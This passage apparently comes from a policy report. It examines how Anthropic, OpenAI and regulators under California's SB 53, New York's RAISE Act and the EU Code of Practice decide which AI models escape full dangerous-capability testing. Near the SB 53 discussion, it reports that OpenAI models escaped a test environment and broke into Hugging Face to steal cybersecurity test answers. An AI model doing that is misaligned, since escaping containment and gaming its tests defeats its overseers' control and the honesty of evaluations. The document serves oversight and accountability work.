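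The policy gives no figure for "significantly". It also counts a model as analysed if the analysis appeared only in a system card, even one based only on automated tests. Under the older rule, only a comprehensive assessment could create a new reference model. Anthropic could now release a series of modestly improved models without having to analyse any of them until the next Risk Report.

Anthropic had revised version 3 of the policy several times by then. Version 3.3, from 26 May, rewrote the threshold for novel weapons and adjusted the rule on analysing individual models. Version 3.4, from 8 July, lets a Risk Report stop at a cut-off date up to 30 days before publication. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a report published on 14 August that covers the period up to 15 July, nine days before the date on the Opus 5 card. The August report therefore did not have to include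 Opus 5, and the first one that did was not due until February 2027, nearly seven months after the release.

### The tests Anthropic ran and the tests it skipped

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel weapons. It already treats its recent models as having reached the first, and it protects them with its ASL-3 safeguards. The open question was whether Opus 5 reached the second. A model reaches that threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, to design and deploy a new chemical or biological agent.

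In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic wrote that it may omit costly work such as uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. It held no expert red-teaming sessions for Opus 5, ran no uplift trials or other evaluations that needed human participants, and did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons. It did run its automated tests on several snapshots of the model, including a version without harmlessness safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test:

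| Test | Opus 5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to obtain a virus (two long tasks) | 0.802 and 0.872 | Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable |
| Virology questions with images | 0.59 | 0.56 for Mythos 5, 0.47 for Opus 4.8 and 0.221 for the average expert |
| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' screening | Succeeded for 7 of 10 pathogens | Similar to Opus 4.8; Anthropic's "low concern" level requires all 10 |
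| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | Above the 75th percentile of 57 human participants on both parts | Comparable to Mythos 5 on design, with a higher median on prediction |
| Predicting which modified virus shells will assemble | Beat a specialised protein model by reasoning alone | Equal to or better than Mythos 5 in all five set-ups |

The last two tests, from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, are relevant to novel weapons. They use unpublished data, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. On this evidence, Opus 5 was at least as capable as Mythos 5.

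### Why Anthropic still ranked Mythos 5 higher

Anthropic's further evidence came mainly from a small experiment in which a model had to plan and run a 24-hour protein-design project with a budget of $10,000. The goal was to design 30 proteins that would bind to GDF-8, which regulates muscle, but not to the nearly identical GDF-11. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran Opus 5 twice, at different effort settings. One run produced 17 unranked designs after it stopped trying to distinguish the two proteins. The other produced no designs, and had no output at all for its last eight hours. In both runs, Opus 5 got stuck in elaborate checks of its own work.

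A variant of the RNA test supports the same conclusion. When the models had 24 hours to improve on eight graded reports from earlier attempts, Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on every measure but one. Opus 5 seems better at short, well-defined problems than at long projects that need judgement about what to do next. Developing a novel weapon would be a long project of that kind, so this weakness is relevant to the threshold.

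The evidence is thin, however. The protein experiment consisted of three runs, only one of them with Mythos 5, and used an early snapshot of Opus 5. Excessive checking may also be easier to fix than a lack of knowledge. The novel-weapons threshold concerns teams with trained scientists, who could notice the model repeating its checks and tell it to move on. Anthropic acknowledged in the card that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers.

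Anthropic's reasoning is also somewhat circular. It skipped the tests with human experts on the grounds that Opus 5 did not exceed Mythos 5, but its automated tests did not show that, and it warned that such tests may miss how useful a model is in real research. A few sessions with biologists would have tested the claim much more directly than three unsupervised runs. Anthropic returned to human-run evaluations for its next frontier model, Mythos 5.1, and *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that the risk determination for that model depends on them.

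### The precedent: Opus 4.8 and chemical weapons

Anthropic had used the same argument two months earlier for Claude Opus 4.8, with Claude Mythos Preview as the reference model. Red-teamers had tested Mythos Preview for chemical weapons risk. They found that it saved time by pulling together the scientific literature but sometimes made careless errors that would have caused an attempt to fail. Anthropic did not repeat this work for Opus 4.8 and considered its chemical risk "bounded by these prior findings", because it was no more capable overall than Mythos Preview on the automated biology tests or on a test of organic chemistry.

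Opus 4.8 was a simpler case than Opus 5 because it trailed its reference model, Mythos Preview, on most tests. It scored 0.77 and 0.89 on the two long virology tasks, against 0.81 and 0.94 for Mythos Preview, and 0.470 against 0.574 on the virology questions. On nine general life-science tests, it did better on one, tied on one and did worse on seven. Mythos Preview had also gone through the full set of evaluations, including expert red-teaming and uplift trials. The comparison was weakest on chemistry, where it relied on biology scores and only one chemistry test.

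Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on two of the dangerous capability tests, but Anthropic discounted both results. On the DNA-screening test, Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic attributed this to the grading script, which it believed had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. On the RNA test, Opus 4.8 was slightly better at ranking all the sequences (0.786 against 0.768). Anthropic then added a measure that counted only the top 5%, reasoning that a real project would develop only the best candidates. On that measure, Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview scored 0.214.

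Both explanations are plausible. But a developer that looks for flaws only in tests where its new model scores higher will tend to conclude that the reference model is stronger. In May, Anthropic named the median quality of a model's designs as one of the two RNA measures that best separate recent models. By July, Opus 5 had scored higher than Mythos 5 on that measure, and Anthropic turned to evidence from outside the automated tests.

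### The argument set out formally

For each threat t, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, let C be a model's capability, R its reach (the people who can use it) and S the strength of its safeguards. A new model adds no risk compared with a reference model if, for every t:

C(new, t) ≤ C(reference, t)

R(new) ≤ R(reference)

S(new, t) ≥ S(reference, t)

If all three conditions hold, anyone who could misuse the new model could already have got at least as much help from the old one, with no more difficulty. The condition on reach is about who the users are, not how many there are. Releasing a model to a thousand unvetted people adds risk even if two thousand vetted researchers already had an equally capable one.

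The conclusion is also only that the new model is no worse than the reference model. To conclude that the new model is safe, the developer needs a sound assessment of the reference model. The EU's code of practice includes a version of this argument with its own conditions.

### Was Opus 5 weaker at every dangerous skill?

The condition on capability has to hold for each threat separately, so an overall ranking cannot establish it. Opus 5's results were mixed:

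| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general capability index | 162.1 | 161.3 |
| Speeding up the training of a language model (harder version) | 14.2 times | 8.4 times |
| Speeding up a low-level computing routine | 449 times | 431 times |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 80.9% | 85.3% |
| Making at least some progress on attacking open-source software | 79.4% of targets | 80% of targets |
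| Complete attacks on the same software | 4 | 13 |
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | 131 | 221 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios solved | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In cybersecurity, Anthropic's own tests support its ranking. Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at turning them into working attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested early versions, found a smaller difference. It judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once inside them. In one simulated network, Opus 5 got one step further than any earlier model, though it averaged fewer steps than Mythos 5. In another, which simulates industrial controls, Opus 5 averaged more steps than Mythos 5.

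On AI research tasks, Opus 5 was 70% better than Mythos 5 at the harder training task but worse at some others. Anthropic no longer relies on these tasks because recent models beat the best human results on nearly all of them. It concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed its threshold mainly because staff who used the model every day did not think it was close to replacing them. It also relied on internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research, which it publishes only in part. The AI research part of the case is therefore the hardest for outsiders to check.

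A new model can outscore the assessed model on a few tests without being more capable overall. If two models are equally capable, each has an even chance of scoring higher on any given test, so over five independent tests the new one has a 97% chance of scoring higher at least once. Requiring it to score lower on every test would therefore be too strict. A developer could allow for small leads by setting a margin in advance, but Anthropic published none for Opus 5, so it interpreted each lead after seeing the result.

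### Could the same people already use the reference model?

The reference model in the biology argument was available to fewer people than Opus 5, which Anthropic released to the general public. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as setting its capability frontier, but named Claude Fable 5 as its most capable generally available model. The condition on reach is therefore not met if the comparison is with Mythos 5.

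The argument would hold if the comparison were with Fable 5, which was already publicly available. Anthropic used Fable 5 as the reference for cybersecurity safeguards and for the risk that the model acts against its developers' or users' interests. For novel weapons, however, the card's argument is based on Mythos 5. A direct comparison with Fable 5 would have made the argument more complete.

Anthropic called Opus 4.8 its most capable general-access model to date. Mythos Preview was more capable but not generally available, so releasing Opus 4.8 gave the public new abilities, even though Anthropic had already seen stronger ones in its own tests. The card partly recognises this by adding two routes to harm that general access opens up, in which a misaligned model undermines research at other AI developers or decisions within major governments. On weapons, the case for public release depended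 on the safeguards, because restricting access to Mythos Preview did not limit what people could do with Opus 4.8.

### Were the safeguards as strong?

For biology, Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same level of protection as Opus 4.8, including classifiers that block dangerous exchanges in real time. For cybersecurity, it used Fable 5's safeguards but loosened one so that any user can have Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code. The safeguards still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs.

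Anthropic's reason is that defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version. That is generally true, but attackers can also read the source code of open-source software. Finding flaws is also the cyber skill in which Opus 5 came closest to Mythos 5. The change probably helps defenders more than attackers, especially since Opus 5 still refuses to build most attacks. But it is still a trade-off, so an argument that the safeguards are no weaker cannot justify it.

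The remaining cyber safeguards held up well in testing. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours trying to defeat them and completed one harmful task, with a method that Anthropic did not expect to work widely. 10a Labs tried for around 16 hours and completed none, and Gray Swan's automated attacker failed after 150 attempts per task.

A list of safeguards in a model's card is weaker evidence than a check that they are running. Constantin reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers had been off for eleven months, across 133 million exchanges, in conversations with contractors who help improve the models. The lapse did not involve the public, so it is not evidence that Opus 5's public safeguards failed.

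### Was the assessment of the reference model sound?

Mythos 5 was a borderline case. Anthropic judged in the model's card that Mythos 5 had not reached the novel-weapons threshold, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. So the fact that Opus 5 is no more capable than Mythos 5 is much less reassuring than it would be if Mythos 5 were far below the threshold.

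The verdict may also depend on the threshold wording introduced in May. The previous threshold covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new one covers models that can replace scarce expertise. Anthropic called the change a clarification and said that its arguments about earlier models held under either version. This is less obvious for Mythos 5, because Anthropic accepted that the model could provide significant help, although perhaps not with weapons on that scale.

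METR also gave reason to doubt Anthropic's verdict on AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on non-public data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for automating AI research. If they had, the statement that Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 would be evidence that Opus 5 had crossed it too.

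According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what current models had done. Comparing two models cannot settle whether the threshold has been met, because the policy counts a doubling in the pace of progress that Anthropic observes or expects.

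Anthropic revised a third judgement soon after the release. The Opus 5 card rated the risk from misaligned actions by Anthropic's models as "very low", carrying over the assessment of earlier models. By the time of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. When a developer changes its view of a reference model, it should also revisit every release it cleared by comparison with that model.

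### Three baselines for "no added capability"

How much a model adds depends on what it is compared with. For Opus 5, Anthropic used its own earlier models as the baseline. The advantage is that a developer knows its own models well and can run the same tests on the new model and the earlier ones. The drawback is that the baseline rises each time the developer assesses a stronger model, even if the public cannot use that model.

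A developer could instead compare its release with rivals' models, on the grounds that attackers can already use those. Anthropic's policy calls this marginal risk analysis and allows it only when deciding whether to go ahead with a model while the risk from the whole industry is high, not as a reason to skip testing. In that case Anthropic must explain how its models compare with competitors' models. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the Risk Report.

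Of the five releases, GPT-4.1 came closest to using the rival baseline. To explain why it had no system card, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the White House commitments, which are limited to models beyond the industry frontier. That was a reason to publish less, not necessarily to test less. Using the rival baseline to skip tests would be risky, because two companies could keep releasing models slightly more capable than each other's without either ever having to assess the total increase.

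The third baseline is a fixed point in the past, before people had capable AI models to help them. OpenAI's High threshold in biology measures against the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses a later date. Its example is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so its baseline already includes some help from AI. A fixed baseline does not rise when a developer or its rivals release a stronger model. That is why Opus 5 could add nothing to the risk from Mythos 5, by Anthropic's argument, and still need the safeguards for a model that might significantly help amateurs make known weapons.

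## California's law: coverage by training compute

In each of the five releases, the developer chose its own criteria, and most of them required judgement. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, instead covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, regardless of what the developer expects the model to be able to do.

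### What the law covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, gives the definition. A frontier model must be a foundation model, meaning one that learned from broad data, produces general output and adapts to a wide range of tasks. Its training must also have used more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The count includes the original training run and everything the developer adds later:

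C = C(original run) + C(fine-tuning) + C(reinforcement learning) + C(other material modifications)

A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with a trillion parameters would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The EU's threshold is one-tenth of California's.

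A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more computing power than the law's threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only when a large developer has a model above the compute threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in October 2025 that, by outside estimates, only a few models were above it.

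Lawmakers narrowed the bill to meet objections. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. In the statute, they acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

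### What a developer must publish

| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about the model at release, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk at release, with the results and the role of outside evaluators | No | Yes |
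| Send the state summaries of risks from using its models internally | No | Yes |

A developer must provide the release information before or when it deploys the model, and can put it in a system card. The duty also covers a "substantially modified" version of an existing frontier model. The developer's framework sets out how it decides which modifications are substantial.

If Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the threshold, this deadline would have ruled out Google's 34-day delay. Under the law, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, even if the model is labeled "experimental." The law makes an exception for access given primarily so that the recipient can develop or evaluate the model. Google could have pointed out that it wanted feedback, but the exception would be hard to claim for a model open to hundreds of millions of people.

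SB 53 requires a large developer to publish how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, and to follow what it publishes, but does not prescribe any dangerous capability test. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims.

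The developer can therefore still write a scope trigger that exempts some frontier models from testing. At release, it must publish a report summarising the assessments it carried out under its framework. An exempt model might have had none, but the developer would still have to publish the report, so readers could see on the day of release that no assessments had been done.

The law also defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than most frameworks do. It requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, so that part of the definition doesn't cover a model that makes a human hacker far more effective.

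### A student trained below the threshold

Suppose that a company trains a teacher model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold. It then trains a smaller student from scratch on the teacher's answers, using 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold. (This is distillation, the method described in the section on Spark.)

As the statute is worded, the teacher's computation doesn't count towards the student's total. The student had its own original training run, and the company used the teacher only as a source of data, without modifying it. The definition doesn't mention distillation. The student is therefore not a frontier model, and the company could release it without a transparency report, even though it would have to publish one for the teacher.

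A regulator might argue that the computation spent on producing the teacher's answers was part of training the student. That would make no difference in this example. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the teacher has a trillion parameters and writes all 17 trillion tokens for a student with 100 billion parameters, the sum is:

- writing the training text: 2 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 3.4 × 10²⁵
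- training the student: 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵
- total: about 4.4 × 10²⁵, less than half the threshold

If the company instead makes its small model by cutting parts out of the teacher and training what is left, it has modified a preceding foundation model. The teacher's original training run then counts, and the total is 3.1 × 10²⁶. The law could therefore treat two small models with the same abilities differently because of how the company made them.

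### New York removed its distillation clause

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally addressed this case. The version the governor signed in December 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing. According to JD Supra, the definition also included a model distilled from a frontier model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, as the thresholds imply, the student in the example would cost about $10 million to train, so the law would have covered it.

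On 27 March 2026, New York's governor signed amendments to the RAISE Act that the governor had negotiated with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed the dollar amount and the distillation clause, and adopted California's approach to defining a frontier model. The student model will be outside New York's definition too when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

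The dropped clause also had weaknesses. As computing gets cheaper, a student model of the same size would eventually cost less than $5 million. The clause also described distillation as producing a smaller model with "similar capabilities" to the larger one, so a developer could have argued that its student model was not similar enough. The developer would still have had to make that argument, which neither state now requires.

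### Other gains that the count misses

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model that another developer trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, then uses 10²⁵ more to make it better at hacking. The result is a frontier model, since the total of 2.1 × 10²⁶ is above the 10²⁶ threshold. However, the statute defines a frontier developer as a person who has used enough computing power to meet the threshold, and this company has used only a tenth of that. It therefore seems to have no duties under the law. The Feyospace-v1 team's results suggest that this kind of additional training can make a model better at hacking.

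The count also excludes the computation used to run the model after training. A developer can let a model reason ten times as long about each problem, or run a thousand copies at once, without adding to its training total. Epoch AI estimated that about half of the gains from Anthropic's first reasoning model came from longer reasoning.

Reinforcement learning does count toward the threshold, but it can add more ability than its share of the compute suggests. Epoch AI roughly estimates that o1's improvement on a science benchmark was equivalent to using nine times the pretraining compute, though it took less than 20% more compute. If a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations improved by the same amount, its count would rise to at most 9.6 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold, but it would perform on that benchmark like a model pretrained with about 7 × 10²⁶. The difference would matter even if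 the estimate were several times too high.

Better algorithms have a similar effect over time. At the 2.8-fold yearly gain that Anthropic once estimated, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach this year will take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.3 × 10²⁵ the year after. At MIRI's estimate of 60-fold, it would take less than 2 × 10²⁴ after one year. The leading companies will probably keep their largest models above the threshold by training them with more compute. The models that drop out of coverage are more likely to be small or cheap, or to come from companies slightly behind the leaders.

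### The case for a number

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can apply it before running any tests, because it knows roughly how much computation a training run will take in advance. Whether training took more than 10²⁶ operations is also a factual question. A trigger based on capability requires either some testing or a forecast of what testing would find, and developers have had the most freedom in making that forecast. For example, OpenAI could defend almost any view of whether GPT-4.1 had a "plausible chance" of reaching High.

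The statute treats this as a reason to be careful when changing the definition. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The present definition is weakest on verification. The law does not require developers to publish training compute at release, so the public has to rely on estimates. Whether SB 53 would have covered GPT-4.1, for example, depends on a figure that OpenAI did not publish with the model. The attorney general could seek the records in an investigation, but a reader of the system card can't. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have imposed duties on the companies that supply computing power, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Those suppliers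 could have checked the developers' figures, since they know how much computing a customer buys.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one of his objections was that the bill set strict standards by model size without enough regard for whether anyone used the systems in high-risk settings. In September 2026, OpenAI called for national safety requirements that are "capability-based". Capability is closer to what matters than computation is, but a law that relied on it alone would again depend on the developer's forecast unless someone else ran the tests or set the scores that determine coverage.

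A compute threshold is also hard to keep up to date. Lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to adjust a definition by regulation, so the department can only recommend changes to the Legislature. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). That order may provide another way to update the threshold.

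### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

For a model over the threshold, SB 53's requirements depend heavily on the developer's own framework. The first dispute over the duty to follow that framework came in February 2026, a few days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments and therefore the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

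OpenAI had tested the model and published the results, but Midas complained that the company appeared to have released it without required safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the model's High rating in cybersecurity was supposed to trigger protections against the model deceiving OpenAI or sabotaging research.

OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework, but called the wording "ambiguous". In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it had always meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had no evidence that the model had that ability.

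OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, because a model that can't work alone for long is less able to carry out a plan against its developer. But OpenAI published this reading in the document for the release that depended on it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the original text ambiguous. OpenAI could also have amended the framework before the release, since SB 53 allows this as long as the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

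The evidence on autonomy was also thin. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for autonomy and relied on substitutes such as Terminal-Bench. The same card reports that testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. The testers were experts using the model as a tool, so this doesn't establish that it could have made that progress alone, but it offers little reassurance.

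OpenAI also used different standards of proof for the two conditions. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. For autonomy, where its tests were weaker, it treated the lack of evidence as enough to leave the safeguards off.

The statute protects a developer that makes a false statement about its compliance if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. On its face, that exception does not cover failing to comply with the framework. OpenAI could therefore believe its reading honestly and still be in breach if a court preferred the other reading. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

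The dispute is relevant to testing because developers write their scope triggers in the same documents and interpret them in the same way. Midas could argue from the scores in a system card, but if a developer interpreted a scope trigger in its own favour, critics might have no scores to cite.

OpenAI has since designated a different document, its Frontier Governance Framework, as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI says this newer document's coverage follows the law's compute thresholds. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds, so it can cover models that the newer document leaves out.

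### Had an internal model reached Critical?

A similar argument followed in July 2026, this time about a capability threshold. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Several safety experts thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that OpenAI did not answer when asked directly.

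The wording could again be read either way. Under one criterion, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the models met the threshold on a plain reading, but conceded that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. The other criterion is that a model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The models' multi-day operation came closer to meeting this one. OpenAI did rate a later model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical.

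SB 53 had little bearing on the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the break-in triggered none of the law's disclosure rules, and that OpenAI then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The Frontier Governance Framework would not have settled whether to halt development either, because its top tier for cyberattacks closely matches the Critical level but doesn't include the promise to stop development.

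When California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, the caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges, among other things, that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

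## The EU Code of Practice: models "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed

The European Union's AI Act also uses a training compute threshold, set at a tenth of California's, but it gives developers more ways to argue for lighter requirements. A developer can try to persuade the European Commission that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, which would exempt the model from the Act's strictest duties. Or it can accept those duties and argue that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, which reduces the outside testing and publication it must arrange.

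### Which models pose systemic risk

The strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The risk must come from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models and must have a significant impact on the EU market. Because this is hard to establish directly, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations qualifies. The Commission can also designate models trained with less compute.

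Article 52 of the Act lets a developer contest the presumption. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the developer can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays covered. This rule requires a developer to convince a regulator, whereas OpenAI decided for itself that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

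More developers may want to use this route as training runs grow. In a statement included in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the EU's official guidance, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They gave o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of covered models. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider raising the threshold and to set up a "rapid and reliable" way to contest it.

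The EU closes part of the distillation gap in California's law. A recital to the Act counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, so the student model in the California example, at about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, would be above the EU threshold. The Commission also treats anything a developer builds from the same large pretraining run as the same model, according to guidelines quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies writing their own frameworks. An incremental update would therefore usually be covered if the original was.

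### What qualifies as a safe reference model

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer that signs the Code commits to a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. The assessment must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

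The chapter also accepts that developers need not repeat assessments that still fit, and Appendix 2 sets out when a comparison can replace some of the work. A developer makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for cyberattacks but not for biology. The earlier model is a safe reference model for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
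2. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The exception for older models is generous. GPT-4.1 was on the market early enough that it could satisfy the first condition, even though OpenAI has never published dangerous capability results for it. The exception matters less as models improve, because a new model must score no higher than its reference model to qualify, and few leading models of late 2026 would score as low as one from early 2025.

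The Code requires the full process for newer reference models, which makes it stricter than Anthropic's current policy. It describes a similarly safe model as one that has skipped parts of that process, which suggests that such a model can't become a reference model. If so, a developer can't let small gains add up over many releases without a full assessment. But the Code doesn't say this outright, and a developer could argue that it completed the process by reusing earlier results.

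### What the developer must show about the new model

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to lead to harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant lightweight benchmark of general ability and of the specific risk. The developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
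3. No known difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

The developer also has to leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

Claude Opus 5 illustrates how demanding the benchmark condition could be, although Anthropic compared it with Mythos 5 under its own policy, not under Appendix 2. Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on the virology questions, which would count against a claim about biological risk. It also scored higher on Anthropic's general capability index, which would count against a claim about any risk. Anthropic would have to show that both gains were negligible or made no material difference to the risk. The Code sets no numerical threshold for either standard, so the exception to "every" depends on the developer's judgement.

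The list of differences in the last condition leaves out who can use the model, which was a weak point in Anthropic's case for Opus 5. A regulator could still object that wider access may create a new route to harm or give other grounds for concern. Elsewhere, the Code lists release strategy and the number of users as possible sources of risk. An earlier version of METR's template, from August 2025, adds "deployment differences" to the list.

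Developers also choose the benchmarks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that the rules give them considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risk, and that differing methods and baselines make results hard to compare between companies. This is less of a problem when a developer compares two of its own models, because it can run the same tests on both. But it could still choose tests that don't measure the skill in which the new model has improved.

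### Which duties become lighter

| Duty | Ordinary systemic-risk model | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model before release | Yes, unless the developer searches and finds nobody qualified | No, for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Yes | No, for that risk |
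| Send the AI Office an updated report every six months, if the model is among the developer's most capable | Yes, with some exceptions | No, if the claim holds for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the model report | Yes, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | No |
| Send the AI Office a report at release | Yes | Yes, with a justification of the claim |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | Yes |

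The developer still has to identify the model's risks, run the benchmarks and decide whether the risks are acceptable. The requirements it can skip are mostly for scrutiny from outside the company. Skipping them saves evaluators' time if the model is as safe as the developer claims, but if it isn't, the outside evaluators who might have noticed don't get access to it.

The public may not learn that a developer has claimed a model is "similarly safe or safer", because the justification goes to the AI Office and the claim removes the duty to publish a summary. The Code says a model must be similar on every risk before the developer can skip the six-monthly update, but it doesn't say whether the same condition applies to skipping the summary. A reading faithful to the Code's purpose would require it for both.

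The AI Office can also accept the full report, including the justification, up to 15 business days after release if it considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The developer must still promptly send an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable, but that report need not include the point-by-point case for similarity.

### Who can challenge a claim

The AI Office is the only body that is sure to see the justification. It can ask for more samples of the model's answers and for records of key decisions, and under the Act it can also test the model. Rival developers, researchers and the public can complain to the AI Office, but the Code gives them no procedure for disputing a claim. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies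 that build on other developers' models. An employee could therefore report that a comparison left out an inconvenient test, but an outsider would have to guess that the developer had made a comparison.

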